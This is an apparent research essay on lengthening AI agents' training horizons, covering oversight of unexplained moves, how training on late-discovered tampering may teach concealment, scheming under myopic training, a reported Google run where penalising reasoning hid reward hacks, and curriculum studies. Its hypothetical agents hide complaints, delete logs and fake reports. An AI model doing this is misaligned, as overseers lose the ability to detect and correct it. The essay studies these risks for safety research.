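Limiting an agent to actions its overseer can judge rules out some good ones. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 was so unusual that some professional commentators first thought it was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. The program had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000. An overseer who rewarded only moves that looked good to her would have taught AlphaGo not to play move 37.

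AlphaGo's reward came from winning, so it could learn moves whose advantages people did not understand. Ngo argues that AlphaGo would have taken years or decades longer if people had needed to understand the advantages of each move before training on it. Christiano describes the same dilemma with an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it works, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do.

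Recordings make this choice less stark. If earlier versions of AlphaGo had sometimes played similar moves and won more often than expected, an overseer could have approved of Move 37 without understanding it. This approach again relies on past success, which is safe in Go because the program cannot fake a win.

In the maintenance job, the safety of approving a method nobody can explain yet depends on how the developers measure success. If the unusual update order brings the company's payment records closer to the bank's, which the agent cannot edit, the engineer has good reason to approve it before anyone can explain it. If it only reduces complaints, she should first find out why. The agent would lose some good methods this way, but mostly those whose benefits nobody can measure independently.

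### Can the overseer stay ahead of the agent?

Shah expects the loss to be small, because the overseer can be stronger than the agent. With amplification, a person and earlier agents judge the new agent as a team, so it can do better than any one person without having to do better than the team. It can still surprise the team with a plan, provided the team could have thought of it. On this view, developers would lose a move like Move 37 only if the whole team failed to understand why it was good.

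Shah also doubts that good judgment always requires predicting outcomes. He thinks people mostly rely on habits and rules of thumb, and work out the consequences only when they face something new.

Ngo thinks this works less well for new strategies, because people don't yet have rules of thumb for them. An overseer who scores each action in advance must foresee every method the agent might learn to use, and may need to be much more intelligent than the agent. Suppose the agent is building a rocket. To reward it for making a particular bolt, the overseer has to know months ahead that the rocket will need that bolt. An overseer who rewards the final result just needs to see whether the rocket flies.

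Shah and Ngo disagree less than it first appears. Shah accepts that if the agent were more intelligent than its overseer, the overseer would probably have to focus on consequences. Ngo said the answer depends on what really happens during amplification, which he wanted to think about more.

Christiano's condition is harder to meet than Shah's argument might suggest, because the overseer has to know everything relevant that the agent knows. Ten copies of an earlier maintenance agent might do better than the new agent on almost every job and still lack one fact that the new agent learned in the latest round. Adding more copies may not help, because they all have the same gaps.

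Short rounds should keep these gaps small, and developers can check for them. They could run the old and new policies from the same saved states, collect the decisions on which the two differ, and ask the team to explain the new agent's choice in each case. If the share of choices the team cannot explain rises from 5% after round 2 to 20% after round 4, the overseer is becoming less able to understand the agent, and the developers should stop lengthening the segments. The true shares could be higher, since some of the team's explanations may be convincing but wrong.

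## Can a longer horizon teach an agent to hide what it does?

A longer horizon could teach an agent to hide its misbehaviour for longer, because training against misbehaviour that people discovered late favours agents that delay discovery. Christiano worked out how this might happen, but nobody seems to have tested whether it does as developers lengthen an agent's horizon.

Suppose developers train the maintenance agent on eight-hour segments, and it learns to raise its score by redirecting complaints to a folder nobody reads. Two weeks later a customer phones to ask why nobody has answered her complaint, and the company finds the folder. The developers then train the agent on those recordings as examples of what not to do. The agent stops redirecting complaints, but the developers don't know what it has learned from them.

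### How training could favour concealment

Christiano's example is also an agent that writes code for a business. An overseer can usually judge the code much better by running it and watching what users do in the first hour than by reading it and asking the agent to explain it, especially if the agent is the better engineer. Developers will be tempted to score the agent on those results. This rewards good code, but it also rewards code that deletes logs, fakes user reports or otherwise tampers with the evidence. The agent doesn't need a long-term goal to do this, because it only has to look good at the end of the hour.

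Christiano expects small cases of such tampering and doesn't think they matter much. He worries about one tempting way to fix them:

1. The agent tampers with evidence that the overseer will see within the segment.
2. People discover the tampering later, from evidence the agent missed, such as a phone call.
3. Developers give those recordings a low score and train on them.
4. The agent stops tampering in that way.

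The agent may have learned not to tamper, or it may have learned only to avoid tampering that people would discover within a few weeks. The new training data fits both equally well. An agent that learned to avoid discovery might still redirect the complaints, but also send each customer a polite message promising a fix within a month. The developers wanted an agent that does eight hours of good work, but this one would plan weeks ahead to keep them from finding out what it did.

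Christiano compares this to *overfitting*, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of the general rule. The developers want an agent that does nothing bad, but they train it on whether they eventually noticed anything bad.

The same thing can happen if developers only choose between agents and never train on the bad examples. Christiano imagines that 5% of agents have long-term goals and 95% have short-term ones, and that all those with short-term goals tamper when they get the chance. If developers discover and discard 90% of the agents that tamper, the share with long-term goals rises from 5% to about 34%. After a second round it is 84%. But if half of the agents with short-term goals never tampered, and developers discarded every agent that did, only about 10% of the remaining agents would have long-term goals. The danger depends heavily on how many agents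 behave well for the right reasons to begin with.

### What happens each time the horizon grows

Developers using this method lengthen the recordings on a schedule. An overseer who moves from eight-hour to 16-hour segments sees faults that didn't show up in the shorter ones. The agent then trains against those faults, which leaves the faults that take more than 16 hours to appear. The same thing could happen at each of the six doublings from one hour to 64.

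Whether it would probably depends on how much more it costs to hide something for longer. If a hack gains $g$ points and hiding it for $h$ hours costs $c(h)$, the hack pays within an $h$-hour segment as long as

$$g > c(h).$$

Suppose the agent gains 5 points by skipping a difficult repair. If it has to hide the fault by continually correcting the wrong charges by hand, and loses a quarter of a point per hour doing so, it loses 2 points over eight hours, 4 over 16 and 8 over 32. In a 32-hour segment, the hack would therefore lower its total score. But if the agent can hide the fault by deleting one log, and loses only a tenth of a point for that, it gains 4.9 points however long the segment is. Lengthening the segments would therefore remove hacks that need constant upkeep, but not those that need only a single early action.

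Gradual lengthening may also make concealment easier to learn, for the same reason it makes honest skills easier to learn. An agent that already hides things for 32 hours only has to extend what it does to reach 64, whereas an agent that went straight from one-hour segments to 64-hour ones would have to discover by chance how to hide something for that long.

Errors in a chain of forecasts can grow even if no agent hides anything. Here, the agent's behaviour affects which errors survive, so the remaining ones are likely to be hard to find. Christiano worries that if developers keep training away every failure they can correct, the remaining failures will be those they can't, such as AI systems permanently taking power from people. In the maintenance job, a much smaller example would be a fault that appears only after the company has deleted its last good backup.

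### Would companies notice in time?

One participant in the same discussion objected that this story requires companies to ignore the danger it describes. Even a superhuman AI would find it hard to hide tampering almost perfectly, so some of the damage would surface and alarm people. Much of it would also fall on the company using the AI, as it does when an employee falsifies the accounts, and companies already spend a lot to prevent that. Competition might still push companies to score agents on results, but only if the agents hid the harm so well that managers did not expect it to hurt profits.

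Another participant replied that companies would train away visible failures, much as people who overuse antibiotics solve an immediate problem with each dose but leave the resistant bacteria alive. The remaining incidents might not cause much alarm, because people would see them as flaws in a steadily improving technique.

Christiano agreed with part of the objection. He thought dangerous tampering would almost certainly do companies some harm, and he didn't expect AIs to be very good at it until training made them good. But a little extra training can quickly fix any problem that is common enough to hurt profits, at least in a capable model. A company that ought to stop when it sees the damage could therefore train the visible problem away instead, which is the step he worries about. He thought companies would probably adopt an easy technical solution if one existed. Without one, he expected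 strong pressure to keep training away visible problems, and an advantage for organisations willing to do so.

He guessed wildly that there was a 40% chance tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time. He also thought developers could probably measure whether training had taught a model to refrain from tampering or only to avoid their tests.

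The objection seems right about the first incident in the maintenance job, since a company that finds two weeks of complaints in a hidden folder will want to know how they got there. If the company then only adds the recordings to the training data, the agent may learn to hide the complaints better. Moving the complaints to a system the agent can't reach would stop this hack at any horizon. Christiano also considers this kind of security, but is uneasy about relying on it because it sets up a lasting conflict between people and the systems that work for them.

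Dividing the work among several AIs does not avoid the problem either. Participants in the discussion considered giving each AI its own short-term measure, such as the number of bugs a tester finds. Christiano liked the idea but pointed out that a tester rewarded for finding serious bugs would exaggerate if it could get away with it. If developers discovered the exaggeration months later and trained on it, they would again give an AI a reason to think months ahead.

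### How far ahead training can reach

The horizon that developers set can differ from the one that training encourages. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AIs might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the second one the *incentivised episode*. It is the period after an action within which training can directly penalise a model for ignoring the action's consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, this period can't exceed six months, because later events can't affect the updates, but it may be much shorter.

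Carlsmith contrasts this with the *intuitive episode*, a natural unit of work that developers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. Even if developers call eight hours of maintenance an episode, training may still encourage the agent to think further ahead than that.

He illustrates the difference with a simple game. Each day, an agent can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If training really ignores rewards after the day ends, the agent should learn to take the point. When Krueger and colleagues tested this in 2020, agents trained with a basic policy-gradient method, which directly makes well-rewarded actions more likely, did learn to take the point. But some agents trained with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, learned to give the points away almost 90% of the time, even though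 the algorithm ignored the next day's reward. An agent that usually gives has usually just received 10 points from the previous day's agent, so Q-learning overestimates the value of giving.

Selection between agents can have a similar effect. Carlsmith describes a procedure in which 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft and developers keep the one that does best in the last game. If an agent could improve its last game by sacrificing earlier ones, the procedure would favour it, even if every training update was based on only one game.

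The loop includes this kind of selection. After training on eight-hour segments, developers compare the new policy with the old one on complete 64-hour jobs and keep the better one. This favours whatever scores well over 64 hours, including concealment that lasts that long. The effect is probably weak, since developers make only one choice per round, and Carlsmith expects such selection to matter much less than direct updates. Training on tampering that people discover late has a stronger effect. If a phone call reveals tampering two weeks later and developers train on the recording because of it, the incentivised episode for that recording is at least two weeks long, even if they meant to use a shorter horizon.

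The value estimate $V_k$ is harder to classify. Carlsmith counts only consequences that have actually happened, so adding a prediction to the score does not lengthen the incentivised episode. But he notes that a perfect predictor could produce the same updates as waiting for the results. So if the value estimate is good, an agent with an eight-hour incentivised episode can still learn to act for the sake of results at hour 64.

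### Long training or short training that generalises

Carlsmith sees different risks in the two ways of getting an agent to work well over long periods. One is to train it on long episodes, such as a month. This does not directly encourage the agent to care about anything after the month, and it penalises the agent for giving up reward within the month to get something later. But an agent that wants high scores has a reason to help with any attempt to take over the scoring that would raise its scores within the month. Carlsmith also suspects that training on long episodes makes the agent somewhat more likely to develop goals beyond the month, because it gets used to thinking about distant consequences. He describes part of this as a hazy intuition.

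Alternatively, developers can train on short episodes and reward actions that seem likely to have good long-term results. This becomes more necessary as tasks get longer, because nobody can run enough year-long attempts at maximising a company's profits. The agent might then learn to care about long-term profits or about the overseer's assessments. Even an agent that cares about long-term profits would be pursuing results that its training could not check. An overseer may be able to predict that a plan will make the company successful in three years but not whether it will harm other people along the way, which someone who waited three years could see. Carlsmith therefore thinks that rewarding predicted results makes it harder to control which long-term goal an agent learns.

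The training loop combines the two approaches. The agent learns about a 64-hour job almost entirely from the value estimate when segments last one hour, and from the results of its own actions when they last 64 hours. Lengthening the segments reduces the risk of mistaken predictions but increases the risk that the agent influences the evidence.

### What a model trained on short tasks will pursue over long ones

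Ngo expected developers to train AIs mainly on tasks with quick feedback and then use them on much longer ones. In the comments on *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI*, he and Christiano discussed what such an AI would pursue.

Christiano saw many ways a model that can plan 100 days ahead might also manage 10,000. It could gather money and other flexible resources, then make another 99-day plan the next day. It could apply a short-term prediction repeatedly. Or, if it had learned to group hours into days and days into weeks, it could group weeks into months. He also thought that training over longer and longer periods, such as 3 seconds, then 30 seconds, then 5 minutes, would gradually eliminate ways of reasoning that don't extend to longer ones. If so, an agent trained on segments of 1 to 64 hours may well be able to plan beyond 64 hours without further training.

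They disagreed more about what the agent would use this ability for. Ngo argued that the long version of a task is often a different task. For example, reducing reported crime over the next ten minutes has little to do with reducing it over a year. He therefore doubted that an agent would carry a narrow goal like this one over to longer tasks. He thought a general habit of following instructions was more likely to carry over, because the agent would have practised it on every task.

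Christiano replied that an agent could just as naturally learn to do whatever the instruction-giver would rate highly, and that this habit earns a higher score in training whenever it conflicts with following instructions. In the maintenance job, an agent that follows instructions fixes the billing system, while one that seeks high ratings makes the complaints stop. Ngo thought the agent would learn to follow instructions first, because early in training it sees the instructions but knows little about the ratings and is bad at fooling people. Christiano thought models were already responding to quirks in how people rated them.

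They also disagreed about how much protection slow feedback would provide. Ngo distinguished feedback cheap enough to train on from slower feedback that developers use only to decide whether to deploy an AI or keep using it. Another participant estimated that developers could spend 1,000 to 10,000 times as much on each judgment of the slower kind, because they need so few. Ngo argued that an agent never trained on the slower feedback would not have learned to game it.

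Christiano expected the difference to be smaller, because developers would look for training methods that also did well on the slow feedback. Going from one second to one month already makes the horizon more than a million times longer, while going from one month to two years makes it only 24 times longer. He worried, for example, about training an AI on human ratings after a week and selecting AIs on ratings after a year, when people really care about ratings after 100 years. Even then, he thought there was a significant chance of getting AIs that did well for a year but not indefinitely. Ngo answered that selection over a year is slow and therefore weak, and that an AI used mostly for separate tasks would have to be quite badly misaligned to carry out a systematic plan to deceive people.

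Ngo's protection gets weaker each time developers lengthen the training horizon. While the agent trains on eight-hour segments, it has not trained directly on reviews of what happened after 32 hours, so those reviews can serve as a check. Once it trains on 32-hour segments, they become part of its score. Developers could keep some of this protection by using some late discoveries only for testing, but they would lose some useful training data.

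Christiano put the chance of getting an AI that stays helpful, if people really tried, at no less than 25 to 50% and no more than 50 to 75%. He found it implausible that helpfulness would extend indefinitely without becoming distorted. He was more hopeful about a series of "short hops", in which each AI only has to remain helpful as it becomes moderately smarter, and can then help train the next one.

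The training loop makes similar hops in task length. Going from 16 hours to 32 requires the agent's good behaviour to carry over to tasks only twice as long, and the 32-hour agent can then help judge 64-hour recordings. But if that agent has learned to conceal its mistakes, it may be a poor judge of whether the next agent conceals its own. The argument for short hops and the argument that concealment will grow both start from this procedure, but they rest on different assumptions about what the agent learns from each newly discovered fault.

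### Why short-sighted training need not make a short-sighted agent

Developers could try to avoid all this by keeping the horizon short. The loan and camera experiments showed that this myopic training removes an incentive to prepare hacks many steps ahead, but neither Ngo nor Christiano expects it to guarantee an agent that thinks only about the present.

Ngo's argument starts from what the overseer has to reward. To train an agent for long jobs, the overseer's approval must reflect the long-term consequences of each action, so the agent benefits from working out those consequences. For any approval function $A$, there is also a reward function that gives the same best policy when the agent trains on all its later rewards:

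$$R(s,a,s') = A(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} A(s',a').$$

In the earlier example, the agent could change the billing database quickly or carefully. Suppose the overseer gives the quick change 48 points of approval and the careful one 55, and that the best next action would earn 40 points after the quick change and 50 after the careful one. With $\gamma = 1$, the equivalent rewards are $48 - 40 = 8$ and $55 - 50 = 5$, which match the hourly scores in that example. An agent trained only on immediate approval learns to choose the careful change, and so does an agent trained on the equivalent rewards plus all later ones. Both do better if they can foresee trouble in hour 50.

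The equivalence assumes that the agent can't tamper with its training. If it can, training on later rewards gives it a reason to seek out chances to tamper, while myopic training does not. Shah accepts Ngo's point about thinking but defends myopic training because of the incentives it removes.

Christiano argues that an agent that picks up a long-term goal during training has a reason to score well if it understands that a low score would lead training to change that goal. Almost any long-term goal gives the agent this reason, but very few short-term goals do, apart from wanting a high score. Training with a one-hour horizon could therefore produce an agent with goals that span years. Testing its behaviour would not reveal these goals, because the agent would behave well whenever it thought a test might affect its training.

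Christiano called this speculative but plausible, and gave a 25% chance that it would both become serious soon enough to matter and resist simple fixes. One reply was that if an agent's goals were stored separately from its planning ability, developers might be able to discourage long-term goals directly, though that depends on how future systems are built.

Training with a short horizon does not stop a model from learning about the long term either. Language models train by predicting the next word, yet Christiano points out that they have a reasonable understanding of how events unfold over long periods.

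Short horizons may still be useful despite these arguments. Another researcher suggested choosing a task of fixed length and trying to do it with systems trained over a shorter horizon. For the maintenance job, this would mean treating the 64 hours as fixed and trying to shorten the training segments, which would mean relying more on the value estimate. Just using the shortest horizon that works at any given time might offer little protection, because that horizon could keep growing along with the tasks companies want done.

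### What happened when Google penalised written reasoning

A recent accident at Google shows that penalising the signs of a hack can hide it. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described a training run in which Google had accidentally penalised shortcuts in the model's written reasoning, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Developers often read this text to look for misbehaviour.

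*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggested reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the scoring process, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change.

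If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The model did not mention about 46 of those, compared with 11 before, while the number it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted hacking-related words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. Dragan and Popa give this run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

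The result resembles Christiano's mechanism in that training reduced the evidence of misbehaviour without reducing the misbehaviour. But the model may not have intended to hide anything, since the penalty could have just made certain words less likely. Google also did not discover hacks weeks later and feed them back into training, or lengthen the horizon, so the run cannot show whether an agent trained on 16-hour segments would learn to hide its hacks for longer than one trained on eight-hour segments.

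METR could not measure GPT-5.6 Sol reliably because the model cheated, which shows that current agents do things they would have reason to hide. But this is weak evidence about concealment, because METR could count only the cheating it found. An increase in hidden hacks from one round to the next would not settle whether the longer horizon taught the agent to hide them, since a later agent would probably also be more capable and might hide more for that reason alone.

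## What happens when language-model agents are trained on longer and longer tasks?

Language-model agents usually learn long tasks better if developers start them on short runs and then lengthen the runs, but the benefit levels off, sometimes well before the runs reach full length. Researchers have mostly tested this on fairly small models (3 to 14 billion parameters) and on tasks of a few dozen steps at most. A program could nearly always check whether the agent had succeeded, so these experiments are much better evidence of what agents can learn than of what an overseer can judge.

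### Copying longer recordings

*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, from October 2026, measured the levelling-off most directly. The researchers trained four versions of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to imitate about 59,400 recordings of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, completing command-line tasks. The versions learned from roughly the first 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens of each recording. Each version attempted every task in the Terminal-Bench benchmark eight times, and the benchmark's own tests checked whether each attempt succeeded.

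| Tokens learned from each recording | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Tasks solved at least six times out of eight | 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Training time in hours | 10 | 22 | 35 | 51 |

Going from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens added 15 hours of training and no successes overall, but it changed which tasks the agent did well. The 16,000-token version did better than the 12,000-token one on 11 tasks and worse on 13. On a task to modernise an old Fortran program, where the build has to fail before the agent can repair it, successes rose from 3 out of 8 to 7. On a web-scraping task that the 8,000-token version had solved every time, the 16,000-token version succeeded only 5 times. When it failed, it had often written a working script, noticed a minor formatting problem, and then either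 tried repeatedly to fix it without success or broken the script in the attempt. The agent seems to have learned from the longer recordings to keep going, which helps only when something still needs fixing.

The study explains the levelling-off as a trade-off. Suppose the agent learns from the first $H$ decisions in each of $N$ recordings. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its imitation error over the full task exceeds the lowest achievable error by at most

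$$B(H) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{C(H) + \ln(2/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Here $B(H)$ is the error that can arise because the agent never saw the later decisions, $C(H)$ measures how many different policies it has to tell apart in the situations it did see, and $c$ is a constant. Lengthening the recordings raises $C(H)$ and, the study assumes, lowers $B(H)$. The second term shrinks with more recordings, so the best length may well exceed 12,000 tokens for a developer with more data. The formula is compatible with Foster and colleagues' result that longer recordings need not carry a penalty, because $C(H)$ cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of policies the agent could learn, however long the job.

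The exact position of the peak is uncertain. The study reports that results varied by about 2.5 successful attempts either way, but that figure comes from testing the same trained model repeatedly. Training a second model on the same recordings could shift the results by more.

### Choosing which recordings to lengthen

The researchers also tried training in two stages, which is closer to training in rounds. They took the 8,000-token version and trained it further on longer recordings, choosing those whose continuations the model already found likely. With $H_1 = 8{,}000$ and $H_2$ equal to 12,000 or 16,000, the score for recording $i$ was

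$$s_i = \frac{1}{H_2 - H_1}\sum_{t=H_1+1}^{H_2} \ln p\left(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}\right),$$

where $x_t$ is the recording's $t$-th token and $p$ is the probability the 8,000-token version gave it. A score of −0.1 means that the model typically gave the expert's next token a probability of about 90%.

Training to 16,000 tokens in two stages, using the 75% of recordings with the highest scores, produced 126 successful attempts, compared with 110 for training to that length in one stage. Most of this improvement came from using two stages, since two-stage training produced 123 successes with all the eligible recordings and 122 with a random 75%. Selecting the highest-scoring recordings therefore added only 3 successes over using all of them, while selecting the least likely 75% reduced the total by 9, to 114.

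Extra training could explain some of the two-stage improvement, because each stage made two passes over its recordings, but it cannot explain all of it. With only the most likely half of the recordings, the two stages took 39 hours in total, 12 fewer than one-stage training, and still produced 122 successes.

The model trained on the least likely 75% of recordings solved 30 different tasks at least once, against 26 for the model trained on the most likely 75%, though it solved fewer tasks reliably. Selecting likely recordings strengthens what the agent can nearly do already, but it loses unusual methods. A cautious overseer might accept that loss, since the discarded recordings least resemble what the previous agent would have done.

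As in Sun and colleagues' simulated control tasks, these recordings showed competent work from start to finish, which the loop's first recordings may not.

### Raising the limit on actions

In reinforcement learning, developers can lengthen the agent's own attempts by raising the number of actions it may take while keeping the tasks the same. The agent gets a single score at the end, normally zero if it runs out of actions, so there is no equivalent of the value estimate $V_k$.

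Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, trained a 12-billion-parameter model to do tasks on websites. After each batch of attempts, they kept the runs judged successful and trained the model to imitate them. In early tests with fixed limits, an agent allowed 5 actions learned quickly, then got worse with more training and often stopped too soon. At first, an agent allowed 20 actions associated success with going back a page or clicking random links, because those actions happened to appear in successful runs. This is a much smaller version of the credit-assignment problem in the billing example.

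They then raised the limit from 10 actions to 30 during training. On WebVoyager, a set of tasks on real websites, the resulting agent succeeded 64.8% of the time. An agent trained with a fixed limit of 10 scored 59.1%, and one trained with a fixed limit of 30 scored 45.2%, below the model's 55.8% before training.

Shen and colleagues also compared two ways of raising the limit over ten rounds. One added a single action each round, and the other raised the limit in steps of 10 until it reached 30. The faster schedule scored 32.25% on 62 test tasks and the slower one 29.5%, a difference of about two tasks. The slower schedule had only reached 20 actions by the end, so we can't separate the effect of a faster increase from the effect of a higher final limit.

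*AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) raised the limit by a fixed amount at regular intervals and tested the method in five environments that scored the agent automatically. A 7-billion-parameter agent trained this way scored 57% in simulated science experiments, compared with 50.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The score also rose from 34% to 38% at answering questions with a search engine, from 92% to 97% in a grid world and from 89% to 91% in a crafting game. On website tasks it rose from 22% to 26% according to the results table, although the paper's text gives 16% instead of 22%. The website scores mostly come in steps of 2 percentage points, which suggests about 50 test tasks, so the gain may be just two tasks.

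In the search environment, Xi and colleagues also tracked training under fixed limits on the number of turns. With a limit of 10, the agent improved faster at first, but then its performance collapsed. The agent limited to 5 turns improved steadily until it reached a ceiling. The agent whose limit rose during training finished with the highest score.

### Letting the agent's successes set the limit

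Developers who raise the turn limit during training still have to decide where to stop. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) first trained separate agents with fixed limits of 10 to 80 turns. On AppWorld, where agents use simulated versions of everyday apps such as email and shopping, a 7-billion-parameter agent's score rose from about 17% with 10 turns to about 60% with 30, counting the best of eight attempts. Limits from 30 to 60 turns gave similar results. On BFCL, a test of calling software functions over several turns, scores were already level from 20 turns to 50.

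Their method sets the limit according to how long the agent's successful runs have been. It looks at the last 100 successes, finds the length $P_{90}$ that 90% of them did not exceed, and adds 10 turns of headroom. After each training step, the limit $K$ moves a tenth of the way to that target:

$$K \leftarrow 0.9\,K + 0.1\,(P_{90} + 10).$$

If 90% of successful runs take 20 turns or fewer, the target for the turn limit is 30, and the limit moves half the remaining distance toward it about every seven steps. The limit can also fall. Zhang and colleagues started one agent with a limit of 10 turns and another with a limit of 50, and both limits settled in the range where longer limits had stopped helping.

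They compared this with fixed limits of 15 and 50 turns and with versions of the two earlier schedules. The table shows average success rates in per cent. The website scores come from Shen and colleagues, who used fixed limits of 10 and 30 actions.

| Test and model size | Short fixed limit | Long fixed limit | Raised in stages | Raised steadily | Set by successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, 12 billion | 59.1 | 45.2 | 64.8 | – | – |
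| WebArena, 12 billion | 23.8 | 19.0 | 26.1 | – | – |
| AppWorld, 7 billion | 21.5 | 31.1 | 37.3 | 36.2 | 39.5 |
| AppWorld, 14 billion | 56.6 | 65.8 | 60.1 | 67.5 | 77.9 |
| BFCL, 7 billion | 66.9 | 60.4 | 55.8 | 69.1 | 71.6 |
| BFCL, 14 billion | 68.8 | 64.1 | 70.5 | 70.2 | 73.6 |

Starting with a long limit was a mistake everywhere except AppWorld, where 15 turns were too few for many tasks. A developer who does not know in advance what kind of task an agent will face is therefore probably safer with a rising limit than with either fixed one. But the rising limit did worse than the better fixed limit in two of the six rows, and on BFCL the 7-billion-parameter agent did worse with it than with either fixed limit.

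The evidence against starting with a long limit is also stronger than the evidence that a rising limit beats a short one. On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on copies of websites, the rising limit beat the short one by 2.3 points. If the two sets of results were independent, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 2 points. On WebVoyager's 427 tasks, the rising limit's lead over the short limit was less than twice the typical chance difference, while its lead over the long limit was almost six times that difference.

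For the maintenance job, basing the limit on past successes would make it respond to the agent's performance instead of doubling on a fixed schedule. The limit would also depend heavily on the overseer, because the method cannot distinguish a real success from a run that only looked successful. If an agent learned to produce long runs that fooled the overseer, the limit would rise to allow them.

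### Chaining short problems into long ones

Developers can also lengthen the tasks themselves. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) joins school maths problems so that each answer becomes a number in the next. In one chain, a babysitter earns \$10. The wallet in the next problem costs ten times that, and the answer is that its buyer needs another \$5. That 5 becomes the number of pages in each letter that someone writes to two friends twice a week, which comes to 1,040 pages a year. Training checks only the final answer. The model writes out a single long solution and does not act in any environment, so the experiment tests long reasoning more than the ability to carry out long tasks.

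In one experiment, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on single problems, then 200 on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five. Its accuracy on chains of five rose from 3.6% to 9.8%. With the same amount of computation, training only on chains of five lowered that accuracy to 1.5%, and training only on single problems barely changed it. Training on a random mixture of all five lengths lowered it to zero and reduced accuracy on chains of two from 35% to 13%. A mixture that contains many easy problems should not do that much damage, so this result may reflect unstable training more than a general problem with mixtures.

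Getting better at single problems was not enough to solve chains of them reliably. Before training, the model solved 83% of single problems but only 35% of two-problem chains. If errors were independent, it would have solved $0.83^2 \approx 69\%$ of those chains. Keeping track of earlier results is apparently a separate skill. Training extended it slightly beyond the chain lengths the model had practised, and accuracy on chains of eight rose from zero to 2.2%.

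Motwani and colleagues also have a mathematical argument for starting short. Let $q_j$ be the chance that the model gets step $j$ right if all the earlier steps were right. The chance of getting the first $h$ steps right is

$$s_h = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_h.$$

When only the final answer counts, the signal-to-noise ratio of a training update is proportional to $N s_h$, where $N$ is the number of attempts. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 64-step job about once in 1.6 million attempts, so training directly on the full job would almost never produce a success.

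Now suppose training adds one step at a time and waits until the agent has mastered it before adding the next. To finish 64 steps at least half the time, the agent has to get each step right about 98.9% of the time. If it then succeeds at a new step 80% of the time, it still completes the longer task at least 40% of the time, so there is plenty to learn from. Under these assumptions, the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows linearly with the number of steps instead of exponentially.

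The same calculation shows the risk of doubling the task length. An agent that completes 32 steps half the time and then has an 80% chance at each of 32 new steps would complete all 64 about once in 2,500 attempts. This assumes that each step requires a separate skill, whereas in practice much of what the agent learned on the first 32 steps should carry over. Smaller increases are still safer if only the final result is scored. The loop can double the length because the overseer scores individual hours as well as the full segment.

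Training may also need a smaller share of long examples than one would expect. Motwani and colleagues found that a set of problems with slightly more short chains than long ones gave the same accuracy as an even spread, provided they trained for longer. The extra training would be worthwhile for the maintenance job, where long recordings are so slow to judge.

### Scoring individual steps

A developer can score intermediate steps so that training doesn't depend on rare final successes. A model trained to produce the step scores Chen and colleagues describe is called a *process reward model*, or step-level reward model.

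The labels for training one can come from a person or a stronger model that reads each step, or from what happened afterwards. In the second case, developers let an agent finish the job several times from the saved state after a step, and record the share of successes. Suppose 14 out of 16 continuations succeed from just before the database change and 12 out of 16 from just after it. The label for the change is then

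$$\frac{12}{16} - \frac{14}{16} = -0.125.$$

This label is very noisy. With a true success rate of around 80%, chance alone would typically move the difference by about 0.14. Reducing that to 0.05 takes about 128 continuations from each state, and the maintenance job has 7,680 actions, so developers would label a small sample of actions and train a model to predict the labels for the rest.

The label, like the hourly score $r'_t$, is the change in the expected result, so a step-level reward model made this way is a value estimate and can reward hacks in the same way. Tao and colleagues' search agents gained from step-level credit, but they had known answers to anchor it.

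In a mathematical model by Motwani and colleagues, giving a score for every correct step reduces the number of attempts needed about as much as their curriculum of starting with short tasks does. The agent first learns the early steps, where it succeeds often, and gradually moves on to later ones without a set schedule. So when step scores are accurate, gradually lengthening the runs may add little. If the scores become less accurate later in the job, a gradual schedule still helps by keeping the agent on steps where they are reliable.

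### Learning a long task and judging one

Of these studies, only Shen and colleagues' needed an overseer whose judgment might fail during reinforcement learning. The others took their scores from environments or answer keys, which were as easy to apply to a long run as to a short one. For the maintenance job, it is uncertain whether long runs can be judged as easily. Turning a 16-hour agent into a 32-hour agent with a perfect automatic check would show that the agent could learn from longer runs, but a person helped by the 16-hour agent might still be unable to tell which of those runs were good.

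Research has concentrated on the first question. When Chen and colleagues searched for papers on long-running agents, only 10 of the 1,419 they kept from the first search were about reliability, oversight or the theory of why long tasks fail. Of these topics, only reliability was one of the search's eight main themes in its own right, and a second search found many more papers on them. Still, papers on training and testing such agents are far easier to find.

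Automatic checks can also be unreliable. Chen and colleagues cite work showing that a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, came from weak tests or from answers that had appeared in the models' training data. They also warn that developers may train agents on step scores and then evaluate them with measures that rest on the same assumptions about progress. An agent that exploited a mistake in those assumptions would do better on both the step scores and the evaluation.

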